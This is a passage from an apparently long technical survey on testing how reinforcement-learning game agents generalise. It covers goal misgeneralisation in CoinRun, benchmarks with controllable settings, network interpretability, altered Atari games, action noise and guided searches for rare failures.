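Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin, with a slightly different result. Even their agents that had always trained with the coin at the end missed the moved coin less often than a policy completely blind to it would have. The coin may have had some influence on those agents, or the difference could come from the training algorithm or the baseline calculation. Armstrong and colleagues note that their own score differs a good deal from the one in the 2021 experiments, and that one of the earlier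 researchers attributed this to a different baseline. Scores on moved-coin levels from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless each paper also reports its own coin-blind score.

### Aligned AI's method

Armstrong and colleagues wanted an agent to work out that its training left two goals open. Their method, ACE, has these steps:

1. The agent trains on default levels and learns which situations earned a reward.
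2. It explores 50 levels with moved coins and stores the images from the first 50 steps of each, without receiving any reward.
3. An algorithm compares the old and new images and proposes two reward functions that both fit the training data. In the experiment, one rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded reaching the coin.
4. A person looks at a typical image for each and picks the right one.
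5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A variant that skipped the human choice and pursued the average of both rewards got it in 65.42%. The company describes the improvement as more than fourfold, based on the agent's lead of 16.20 percentage points over the coin-blind program, compared with 3.63 for the baseline agent. The share of levels solved rose by 12.57 points, and the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels.

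The paper presents the misgeneralisation problem in CoinRun as solved, and the company has an interest in that conclusion. The algorithm in the third step is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it from the paper. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also practised on levels with moved coins, and the paper does not separate the effect of that practice from the effect of the new reward. But the extra training took only 0.05% as many steps as the original 200 million, which suggests that the standard agent already had most of the skills it needed to reach moved coins. This fits the stricter definition of goal misgeneralisation.

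### Asking a mentor for help

Another approach has the agent hand over control when something is unfamiliar, without changing its goal. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained one PPO agent on default CoinRun levels and a second, the mentor, on levels with moved coins. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with moved coins, and whenever it handed over control, the mentor chose the action for that step.

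At first the agent asked for help when its policy was uncertain, for example when its most probable action had a lower probability than usual in training. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, and all of them raised the score. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view.

These measures record uncertainty about the next action, and an agent that has learned to run right has little reason to be uncertain as it passes a coin. Trinh and colleagues therefore tried to detect unusual images directly. They trained a model to enclose data from ordinary levels in the smallest possible sphere and counted points far from the centre as anomalies. They tried this with the raw images, in which the coin takes up very few pixels, and with the internal features that the agent's network computes from the image.

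Both versions did better than the uncertainty measures, though the version with raw images was only barely better. Neither beat an agent that asked for help at random moments. Random requests are spread over the whole level, so the mentor sometimes takes over before the agent has passed the coin.

To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two controllers directly on the moved-coin levels to choose which agent acts at each step. This isn't usable in practice because it requires training on levels that are supposed to be unfamiliar, but it shows what information is available. The controller that received the raw image selected the second agent 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was out of view. The controller that received only the first agent's internal features selected the second agent 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% without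 it. It had learned to do so near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If so, no detector that relies on those features can register that the coin has moved. Their evidence is indirect, because a controller can fail to use information that the features contain. Both controllers did far better than all the practical methods and also beat the mentor playing alone, so the problem is recognising when to ask the mentor for help.

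*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, turns the problem into a benchmark with several games. The agent never interacts with the expert during training and has to decide during the test when to hand over control.

### Average return and largest regret

If a small share of levels with moved coins can correct the goal, a training method could look for such levels and use them more often. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study methods that do this by measuring regret. The regret of a policy π on level *x* is the best possible return on that level minus the policy's own:

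*G*(π, *x*) = max<sub>π′</sub> *V*(π′, *x*) − *V*(π, *x*)

Here *V*(π, *x*) is the expected return of π on level *x*. An agent that runs past a reachable coin has high regret. Every policy has zero regret on an impossible level, because no policy could do better.

Standard training draws levels from a fixed distribution, a practice called domain randomisation, and maximises the average return. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the policy's largest regret, as if an adversary always picked the levels on which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible return.

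Two imaginary policies play a maze game in which finding the cheese earns 1 point. All mazes are solvable. The cheese is in the corner on 99% of training levels and off the route to the corner on the rest.

| | Always goes to the corner | Goes to the cheese, but fails 2% of the time on every level |
|---|---|---|
| Average return in training | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Largest regret on any level | 1 | 0.02 |
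| Average return with the cheese always elsewhere | 0 | 0.98 |

Maximising the average selects the policy that ignores the cheese, while minimising the largest regret selects the one that looks for it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about this contrast. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy gets an intended return more than a constant *C* below the best possible. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. The training distribution has a share α of distinguishing levels, the later distribution has a larger share β, and all other levels in both are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training counts as successful if it produces a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible.

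According to the first theorem, successful training can still produce a policy with the wrong goal whenever α ≤ ε. The proof constructs one:

1. Take a policy that pursues the proxy optimally on every level, and does so at the expense of the intended goal on distinguishing levels.
2. On non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing.
3. On distinguishing levels it loses at most 1 point, so its average loss in training is at most α.
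4. Since α ≤ ε, training counts as successful.
5. On the later distribution, it loses more than *C* on each distinguishing level, and therefore more than β · *C* on average.

The theorem shows that a nearly optimal average does not rule out this policy, but it does not establish how likely training is to find it.

The second theorem shows that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best average return on any distribution over the same levels. If a policy can see which level it is on, it could in principle play each one optimally, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of this optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so at most ε on average. Unlike the bound on failures when the mix of levels changes, this guarantee does not weaken as some levels become more common.

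The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it requires that the reward on those levels be correct and that the agent see the whole level. CoinRun shows only the area around the character. In such games the bound is looser, because even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret.

Maximising the lowest return would not offer the same protection. If one level is impossible, every policy has a lowest return of zero, so good and bad policies score the same under this objective.

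### Minimax regret in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three games where a mouse moves through a maze on a 15 by 15 grid. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels. The table's last column shows roughly how large the share had to be before domain randomisation produced agents with the intended goal.

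| Game | Ordinary training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and reached the proxy goal on the test levels, so they had kept their skill. The 2% that greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun is evidently not a general threshold. In Cheese on a Dish, much longer training lowered the required share only slightly.

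The researchers compared domain randomisation with two methods that choose training levels by regret. Robust prioritised level replay, or PLR<sup>⊥</sup>, samples levels from the training distribution, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the changed levels if their regret is high.

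Both methods need a value for the best possible return on a level. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there. The researchers also tried the exact value, which they calculated with a program that solves each maze.

In Cheese in the Corner, when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, all versions of the regret-based methods produced agents that found moved cheese, but domain randomisation failed. The regret-based methods succeeded because an agent had high regret on distinguishing levels as long as it ignored the cheese, so the store of levels gave them a much larger share of its training than they had in the original distribution. ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

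Each of the other versions failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low. PLR<sup>⊥</sup> with estimated regret was the least robust, since it can only replay distinguishing levels it has already come across. In the main experiments, ACCEL could copy and alter such levels but not create them from ordinary ones. When the researchers allowed changes that could create them, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralisation even with no distinguishing levels in the original distribution. The designer still has to include the right kind of change, such as moving the cheese, among those ACCEL can make.

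In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomisation. Distinguishing levels there have only three chests, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. If its best past return on a level is low, the estimate is low even when the true regret is large. The store filled with the wrong levels, and ACCEL's changes seem to have added more of them. ACCEL with exact regret avoided this problem, but calculating exact regret requires a program that can already solve every level.

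## Experiments that change the images, the dynamics or the actions

The researchers had to modify CoinRun for the moved-coin experiments, which changed only one feature of the game. An unmodified Procgen game accepts only a seed and a choice between the easy and hard settings. A new seed changes the layout, objects and textures at once, so when an agent fails on a new level, its score does not show which of these changes caused the failure.

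When the tester controls a generator only through a seed, test designs can differ in the number of training levels and in little else. Kirk and colleagues consider this the main drawback of such generators. To find out how an agent handles one kind of change, such as more obstacles, a researcher has to label the generated levels or analyze the generator's code. It is also hard to check that a test level combines features in a way that never occurred in training.

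They still want some random generation, because settings chosen by hand rarely give enough variety in the layouts. They recommend combining the two, as in Obstacle Tower, a 3D game in which the program generates the floor plans and the researcher controls the visual features.

Kirk and colleagues surveyed 55 environments, of which 29 could vary the images and 19 the dynamics. They explain that changing how a simulator draws a scene is generally easier than building one with adjustable physics. This may be why there is much more evidence about altered images than about altered dynamics.

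### Games whose settings the tester controls

Tan, Wang and Wang's *C-Procgen* (2023) rewrote the generators of all 16 Procgen games to expose more than 200 settings. A tester can set the character's speed and jumping ability, the size of the visible area, the rewards and the number of sections in a level. The program can also report which settings it drew for an episode, so a tester can sort failures by setting. The games take about 10% longer to run than in the original Procgen.

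This answers the objection in principle, since a tester could train agents with normal jumps and then weaken the jump. However, Tan and colleagues report no results from trained agents and acknowledge that C-Procgen has no standard test. With so many settings, two studies can easily choose different ones, which makes their scores impossible to compare.

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) provides a standard test for changes to the images. It introduces a platform game in which an agent has to run and jump to the right, with 93 parameters that control the appearance and other features. The benchmark has 34 pairs of settings. Each pair has one setting for training and one for testing, which differ in a single visual parameter but have the same physics and rewards.

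If *s* is the true state of the game (where everything is), *o* the image and ξ the visual settings, the agent's behaviour in state *s* is

π<sub>ξ</sub>(*a* | *s*) = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *O*<sub>ξ</sub>(*o* | *s*) · π(*a* | *o*)

Here *O*<sub>ξ</sub>(*o* | *s*) is the probability that the game draws state *s* as image *o*, and π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* when it sees that image. Changing ξ affects only the first factor. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that, for an agent without memory, changing the images is equivalent to changing the policy in an unchanged game. A lower score must therefore come from the agent's response to the new images, not from a harder task.

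They trained ten PPO agents per pair for 25 million steps each and regularly tested them under both settings. An agent succeeds if it covers 490 units of distance, nearly the whole course. The table gives the averages for the six groups of changes, which the benchmark calls axes.

| Axis (number of pairs) | Example of a change | Success, training images | Success, changed images | Fall in distance covered | Fall in return (points) |
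|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (9) | Shifted colours | 83% | 11% | 12% | 448 |
| Lighting effects (3) | Four lights added | 82% | 16% | 21% | 501 |
| Layout colour (1) | Cyan to red | 86% | 32% | 4% | 161 |
| Background (10) | Black to purple | 90% | 42% | 30% | 818 |
| Distractors (6) | Shapes that look like the agent | 81% | 56% | 4% | 129 |
| Agent's appearance (5) | Circle to skeleton | 76% | 60% | 2% | 116 |

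Reward and task completion both fell on every axis, but not in proportion. Changing the background reduced return almost twice as much as applying a filter, yet filters reduced the success rate much more. The way the reward is calculated explains most of this difference. An agent earns points for covering new ground and loses points for jumping, standing still and taking time. If it runs most of the course and then gets stuck, it keeps the points for its progress but has not completed the task. With random colour jitter, the agents covered slightly more distance than with the training images, but their success rate fell from 80% to 7%.

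The contrast is even sharper for two policies that ignore the screen. A program that always presses right and jump completes the course 59% of the time, with a return of about −5,000. Random play never completes it but has a higher return, about −3,900.

When the filters, lighting, layout colours or backgrounds were changed, the trained agents completed the course less often on average than the 59% achieved by a program that cannot see it. In these cases, an agent that misreads the new images evidently does worse than one that ignores them.

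Success on the training images did not reliably predict success on changed ones. Agents trained with a skeleton character on a black background completed 95% of episodes, but only 1% when the background was purple. Agents trained with the same character and three background pictures completed 97%, and 98% with a picture they had never seen. Variety in training also helped with plain colours. On a mixture of purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, agents that had seen only black fell from 90% to 1%, while agents that had seen red, green and blue fell from 80% to 65%.

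Artificially varying the training images helped less. Cherepanov and colleagues covered parts of the images with random colours, much as in the CoinRun experiments. Agents trained this way completed every episode on the training images and beat the ordinary agents on seven of the eight hardest pairs, but completed only 23% of episodes with four lights added and 3% with the colours shifted. Cropping and resizing the images made training fail altogether, possibly because the agent needs the exact positions of objects on the screen to time its jumps.

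The averages are not a general ranking of visual changes, because the researchers chose the 34 pairs after a trial run with the same kind of PPO agent and deliberately included both mild and severe failures. They also recorded the best value each measure reached during each training run. This makes the success rates optimistic, since finding the best moment requires testing on the changed images. It also means that the return and the success rate in a row may come from different moments. Adding memory to the agent, or using another network or training method, could change the order of the axes.

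### Inside a CoinRun network

KAGE-Bench shows which changes an agent fails to handle, but not which features of the image its network responds to. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines this in a CoinRun agent trained on newly generated levels for about 2 billion steps. The agent played the original version of the game and failed on fewer than 1% of levels.

They started from the critic, the output that estimates how likely the agent is to finish the level, and traced its estimate back to the objects on the screen:

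1. They took the output of the network's third convolutional layer, a list of numbers *a* that describes each part of the image.
2. They calculated how much each number contributed to the critic's estimate, *F*(*a*).
3. They combined the contributions into a few components, each of which tended to respond to one kind of pattern.
4. They looked up the game images in which each component was strongest, to see what it detected.

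The contribution in the second step is

contribution<sub>*i*</sub> = *a*<sub>*i*</sub> · ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*F*(α*a*)/∂*a*<sub>*i*</sub> dα

This formula gradually scales the layer's output from zero (α = 0) to its actual value (α = 1) and adds up the effect of number *i* along the way. The contributions of all the numbers add up to the critic's estimate minus its estimate when the whole layer is set to zero.

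Some components responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Others responded to the ends of platforms and the edges of boxes and walls. Coins usually raised the critic's estimate, and hazards usually lowered it.

An agent may have a component that detects coins without having learned to pursue them. In ordinary CoinRun levels, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end. Hilton and colleagues point out that if the estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions work equally well while the coin and wall appear together, but they give different estimates if the coin is moved elsewhere.

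The researchers also found two cases in which the network detected an object that was not there. In one, it detected a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, because the shape happened to be next to a wall. The critic's estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. In the other, it detected the grey-blue character, crouching in front of a mottled background, as a buzzsaw. The estimate dropped from 94% to 85%, again for one step. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

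Some of the agent's real failures had a different cause. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. The network had no memory and received only the current image, so it could not take the hidden buzzsaw into account.

To check their labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that it would ignore one component. If *v* is the component's direction in the layer's output, the edit multiplies the output by

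*P* = *I* − *v* *v*<sup>T</sup> / ‖*v*‖<sup>2</sup>

before passing it on, where *I* is the identity matrix. This removes everything that points in the direction of *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. They then tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character had collided with. They also ran the unedited network on a version of the game that did not draw the buzzsaws.

| Network and game | Levels failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
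|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

As intended, the buzzsaw edit raised failures at buzzsaws about 34-fold, while the agent dodged enemies as well as before. The increase for enemies moving right in the third row may come from enemies that turned around. The edit produced only about 39% of the extra failures that truly invisible buzzsaws caused, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Repeating the edit raised this share to around 50% at most before other abilities suffered.

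Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels. Agents trained on 100 levels solved 62% to 64% of new levels, and their components responded to irrelevant background objects. The critic seemed to have memorised how many steps remained in each level. Agents trained on 100,000 levels solved about 99% of new levels, and two researchers judged 70% to 96% of their components interpretable. These judgements were subjective, and the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, so Hilton and colleagues treat the interpretability percentages as illustrative.

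A high score on held-out levels therefore went together with detecting the right objects, which supports the usual test. But the detection was crude. CoinRun randomises where objects are and uses only a handful of visual patterns for each. Hilton and colleagues believe that the network finds them through simple shortcuts, such as small configurations of pixels in certain colours, which work well on the game's own images and unpredictably on others. Such an agent could solve 99% of new levels and still miss a redrawn buzzsaw. The large losses from changed colours and lighting in KAGE-Bench fit this explanation, although they come from a different game and network.

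### Small changes chosen to mislead the network

An adversarial attack makes much smaller changes to the image than the filters in KAGE-Bench, which a person would notice immediately. An attacker who knows the network can calculate whether to lighten or darken each pixel to make the agent's preferred action less probable. Making these tiny changes to every pixel at once can make the agent choose a different action, although the picture looks practically the same to a person. Random noise of the same strength usually does much less damage because its effects on the network largely cancel out.

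Researchers have studied attacks of this kind on trained game-playing agents since at least 2017. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) mentions them as a vulnerability that is hard to understand while so little is known about how agents generalise.

A high held-out score does not guarantee resistance to such attacks, because the game itself almost never produces an attacked image. The two could still be correlated. Agents that train on more levels might score higher on new levels and also learn features that make them harder to fool, or they might rely on the same small pixel patterns and be just as easy to fool.

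None of the CoinRun and Procgen experiments discussed so far measured whether agents with higher held-out scores also solve more levels under attack. Hilton and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, to make its features easier to visualise, but they report no results on resistance to attacks. A direct study would train agents on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels, attack all of them with the same limit on the change per pixel, and compare their held-out scores with the share of levels they solve under attack.

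### Atari games made easier

If an agent fails when gravity is doubled, it may have learned too narrow a skill, or the game may have become harder for everyone. Changes to the images don't create this ambiguity. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoid it by making games easier.

Some experiments alter classic Atari games by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in the altered version all the cars stand still. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and their coconuts disappear, so the player can walk to the goal safely. In Pong, the opponent stops moving whenever the ball flies towards the agent. Some changes affect only colours, and others shift the shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels.

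An agent that has learned to cross a road by watching for gaps between cars should find the task easier when the cars stop. If its score drops, the task's difficulty cannot be the reason, so the policy must have depended on something that the change removed or altered. In Pong, earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents had learned to judge where the ball was from the position of the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball.

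The argument depends on the altered games being easier, so the researchers also tested people. Over 120 participants each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze, so added difficulty could still explain the agents' results in those two games.

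The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. Their scores fell on most of the altered versions, even after the researchers subtracted the score of random play on each version. The agents trained with IMPALA, which used a larger network than the other methods, coped best, but they still lost more than half of their performance on 10 of the 15 games. Because they started from such a high level, they still scored above expert human players on average across a wider set of altered games.

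Other agents received a list or simplified map of the objects instead of the raw image. Changed colours hardly affected them, but most rule changes still did, so better perception evidently solves only part of the problem. One type, which used decision trees, lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

The comparison probably overstates the difference between people and agents. Delfosse and colleagues chose the 15 altered games because they expected people to do well on them and most agents did badly. The participants could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, whereas the agents' networks stayed fixed. In Pong the agent relied on a specific shortcut, but other failures on easier games may occur because the network responds erratically to situations that were absent from its training, such as a road full of parked cars.

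Atari games are not procedurally generated, and the agents trained on one fixed version of each, so they had no held-out levels and no solved-level rate that could have predicted the failures. The experiment shows that skill at a fixed game can fail to carry over when the game changes. It does not show whether practice on thousands of generated levels, with cars at many different speeds, would have prevented the losses.

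### Random actions

A tester can also leave the game as it is and interfere with the agent's actions. For Atari games, researchers have often done this to catch agents that replay a memorised sequence. With "sticky actions", the game executes

*A*<sub>*t*</sub> = *a*<sub>*t*</sub> with probability 1 − ζ, and *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub> with probability ζ

where *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the action that the agent has just chosen and *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub> the one before it. A common value of ζ is 0.25. A program that replays a fixed sequence without looking at the screen soon goes wrong, because a single repeated step can put every later step in the wrong place.

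Zhang and colleagues tested whether such noise also reveals when neural networks have memorised their levels. Their agents moved through small mazes, collecting objects worth points and avoiding objects that cost points. The best possible score was always 2.1. To measure pure memorisation, they made some training mazes random. In the extreme case, each object was equally likely to be good or bad, whatever it looked like, and which it was depended only on its place in that maze. Nothing learned in one of these mazes helps in another, so a high training score must come from memory.

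The best agents scored between 2.0 and 2.1 on up to 1,000 such mazes, and 1.2 on 10,000. They scored below zero on new mazes.

When the researchers added sticky actions, random starting positions or both to the mazes on which agents had trained, overfitted agents still scored high. Agents that had trained on ordinary mazes did too. The best agents trained on only 10 ordinary mazes scored −0.1 on new ones, while agents trained on 10,000 scored 2.1. When tested with sticky actions on their own training mazes, the two groups had almost indistinguishable scores.

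The agents could cope with repeated actions because they had memorised what to do in each situation rather than a fixed sequence of actions. A repeated action moves the agent one square off its path, where the image matches or closely resembles one from training, so the agent finds its way back. Withstanding noise on familiar levels was therefore no evidence that an agent could play new ones.

The CoinRun results seem to support the opposite conclusion. Random actions during training and a larger entropy bonus (PPO's reward for spreading probability over several actions) each raised the score on held-out levels more than any of Cobbe and colleagues' regularisation techniques did.

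The two results are compatible because the studies used randomness for different purposes. Zhang and colleagues added it after training, to see whether it would reveal an agent that had memorised its levels. Cobbe and colleagues added it during training, where it affects what the agent learns. Adding randomness during training can improve agents even if adding it afterwards doesn't reveal which ones have memorised their levels.

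Random actions could improve training in at least two ways. If the game replaces 10% of actions and each replacement changes the path, a 100-step path has a 0.9<sup>100</sup> chance, or about 0.003%, of going exactly as planned. The agent therefore meets many more situations in each level, and a general rule such as "jump before a chasm" becomes more useful relative to memorising an action for each image. Random actions near a chasm can also kill the character, so training may favour policies that keep a safe distance from hazards, which also helps on new levels. Neither study isolated these mechanisms.

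Zhang and colleagues found that randomness during training also helped, but only slightly. Random starting positions improved test scores "a bit", and sticky actions gave similar results. The agents could still fit random mazes almost perfectly. The difference from CoinRun may be partly due to the different games and kinds of noise. It may also matter that no training method can raise test scores in mazes with completely random rewards, because there is no general rule to learn.

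In the CoinRun experiment, practice with random actions raised the held-out score. This does not show that an agent with a high held-out score is resistant to random actions, because it could have reached that score by training on more levels, without ever having to recover from an action it did not choose. To measure this resistance, a tester has to replace some of the agent's actions with random ones on held-out levels and report the success rate for each replacement probability. The tester should also state how the agent chooses its actions, because an agent that samples them already acts partly at random.

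## Searches for levels on which the agent fails

In the tests described so far, the tester chose the levels and changes before the agent played. In a search, the agent's results on earlier levels determine which level it plays next. A search can find failures that a random sample of the same size would almost certainly miss.

### Sampling levels and optimising over them

A random test estimates the average of the per-level solve probability *s*(*x*) over the generator's levels. A search looks for the minimum:

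min<sub>*x*∈*X*</sub> *s*(*x*)

Here *X* is the set of levels that the search can reach. If an agent always fails on one level in 100,000 and solves all the others, a random test of 10,000 levels has only about a 10% chance of including a failure.

A simple search has four steps:

1. Generate a few levels and let the agent play each one several times.
2. Keep the level with the lowest success rate.
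3. Make small changes to that level, such as moving a wall, and test the new versions.
4. If the agent does worse on a new version, keep that one instead, and repeat from step 3.

A step-by-step search works only if similar levels give similar results, so that a slightly harder level is a step towards one the agent cannot solve. Neighbouring CoinRun seeds produce unrelated layouts, so changing the seed step by step is no better than random testing, and the tester has to edit the layout directly. If the agent is very good and the tester records only success or failure, nearly every level gets a perfect score, and the tester cannot tell which levels are closer to making the agent fail.

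### Simple mazes that defeat strong agents

*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for failures in a 3D game in which an agent with a first-person view has to find a goal in a generated maze. Reinforcement-learning agents had recently reached human-level average performance in this game. The researchers optimised the structure of the mazes and found some, including surprisingly simple ones, in which these agents failed to reach the goal.

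These mazes are simple, so the search did not just find mazes that are hard for everyone. The failures also transferred to other agents, even those with significantly different network architectures. A quirk of one network is unlikely to explain this, so the cause may be something the agents shared, such as a bias in the mazes they had trained on. Because failures transfer, a tester can reuse mazes that defeated one agent to test the next without a new search.

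Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, looked for a varied collection of mazes instead of a single worst one. They tested an agent trained with ACCEL, the method that edits stored levels on which the agent has high regret. The search favours solvable mazes and fills a grid with them, sorted by the number of wall cells (0 to 256) and the average length of the agent's path. The researchers averaged the agent's results over 50 episodes per maze. A path length of 648 steps means the agent did not reach the goal.

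Running the agent 50 times on every candidate is slow, so the method also trains a neural network, called a surrogate, to predict the outcome:

1. The agent plays random mazes, and the surrogate learns from the results.
2. The search fills a provisional grid using only the surrogate's predictions.
3. The agent plays a selection of mazes spread evenly over this grid.
4. The search adds the successful candidates to the real grid, retrains the surrogate on the new results and repeats from step 2.

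With the surrogate, the search needed about 34,000 maze evaluations to build a collection as good as one that took 100,000 evaluations without it. Collections were compared by how many cells of the grid contain a solvable maze. The surrogate's predictions of path length were off by about 97 steps on average, so the agent still had to play the mazes to confirm the predictions.

One of the generated mazes had very few walls, yet the agent got stuck in the top half and ran out of time. In another, the agent reached the goal despite many walls and several dead ends. The number of walls is evidently a poor guide to which mazes are difficult for this agent, and a tester who only added walls could have missed the failure in the first maze. The collection can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, because the search is designed to fill the grid evenly, regardless of how often the usual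 generator produces such mazes.

### Estimating rare failure rates

A search can also help measure how often an agent fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues did this in two simulations in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). In one, an agent drives a car on generated tracks and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, an agent controls a humanoid body from a random starting pose and fails if it falls. The track or the starting pose serves as the level.

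The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of 10,000 episodes, the number used in the CoinRun experiments, would have a 91% chance of containing no falls. Even with 300,000 episodes, more than the agent needed for training, the chance of seeing no falls would be more than 6%.

When an agent rarely fails, there is also too little data to learn where it fails. Uesato and colleagues therefore used data from weaker versions of the same agent, from earlier in training, which fail much more often. The training program can record each starting condition and its outcome without extra runs. They trained a network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To find a failure of the final agent, they drew many conditions from the usual distribution, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted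 risk, and repeated this until it failed.

The table compares this search with random testing. The first two rows are medians over five agents. The times include training the predictor. The last two rows show how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to the first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
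| Episodes to the first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time to the first failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to the first failure, guided search | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

These methods reduce the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by less than they reduce the testing needed to find a failure, because a search can stop after one failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure the agent has.

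A test that concentrates on risky conditions will see too many failures, so the estimate has to correct for this. Let *P*(*x*) be the usual probability of condition *x* and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the guided test. If *C*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 when episode *t* ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

*F* = (1/*n*) · Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *C*<sub>*t*</sub> · *P*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>)/*Q*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>)

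A failure in a condition that the guided test makes ten times as common therefore counts as a tenth of a failure. The expected value of each term is

Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *Q*(*x*) · (1 − *s*(*x*)) · *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *P*(*x*) · (1 − *s*(*x*))

The right-hand side equals the true failure rate for any *Q*, as long as every condition in which the agent can fail has some chance of appearing in the test. A poor predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

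The variance is smallest when *Q*(*x*) is proportional to *P*(*x*) · √(1 − *s*(*x*)). In practice, the test program draws a condition from the usual distribution, accepts it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk, and otherwise draws again. Rejecting a condition takes little compute because the agent never plays it.

Suppose the car crashes 4% of the time on the 1% of tracks that are difficult and 0.01% of the time on the others, so the overall crash rate is about 0.05%. If the predictor is exact, the program accepts difficult tracks with probability √0.04 = 0.2 and the others with probability √0.0001 = 0.01. Difficult tracks then make up about 17% of the test, and the car crashes about 14 times as often as in a random test. Each crash on a difficult track counts as 0.06 of a crash and each crash on another track as 1.19, so the expected estimate of the overall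 crash rate is still about 0.05%.

The predictor has to identify which conditions are riskier than others, but it can overestimate every risk by the same factor without harm. The search still tries the same conditions in the same order, and the correction cancels the factor out of the estimate. The method therefore depends on weak and strong versions of an agent failing under similar conditions. Failures transferred between agents in the 3D mazes, which makes this more plausible, but it will not hold for every agent. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search that repeated the conditions that had caused failures in training. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, which had learned to handle those poses but still fell from others.

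In another experiment, the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. With guided testing, the researchers picked a version that failed less than a third as often as one chosen by random testing would be expected to. The 36 versions with perfect scores evidently differed in reliability, even under conditions drawn from the usual distribution.

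### The worst-share success rate

A tester who doesn't want to build a predictor can sample many levels and look more closely at the ones where the agent does worst. The worst-share success rate, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is

*W*<sub>α</sub> = the average of *s*(*x*) over the α% of levels with the lowest *s*(*x*)

At α = 100, this is the ordinary solved-level rate. As α shrinks, it approaches the minimum that a search looks for.

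Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, proposed the following test for methods that choose an agent's training levels:

1. Sample 10,000 random levels, leaving out those in which the goal is unreachable.
2. Let the agent play each level ten times.
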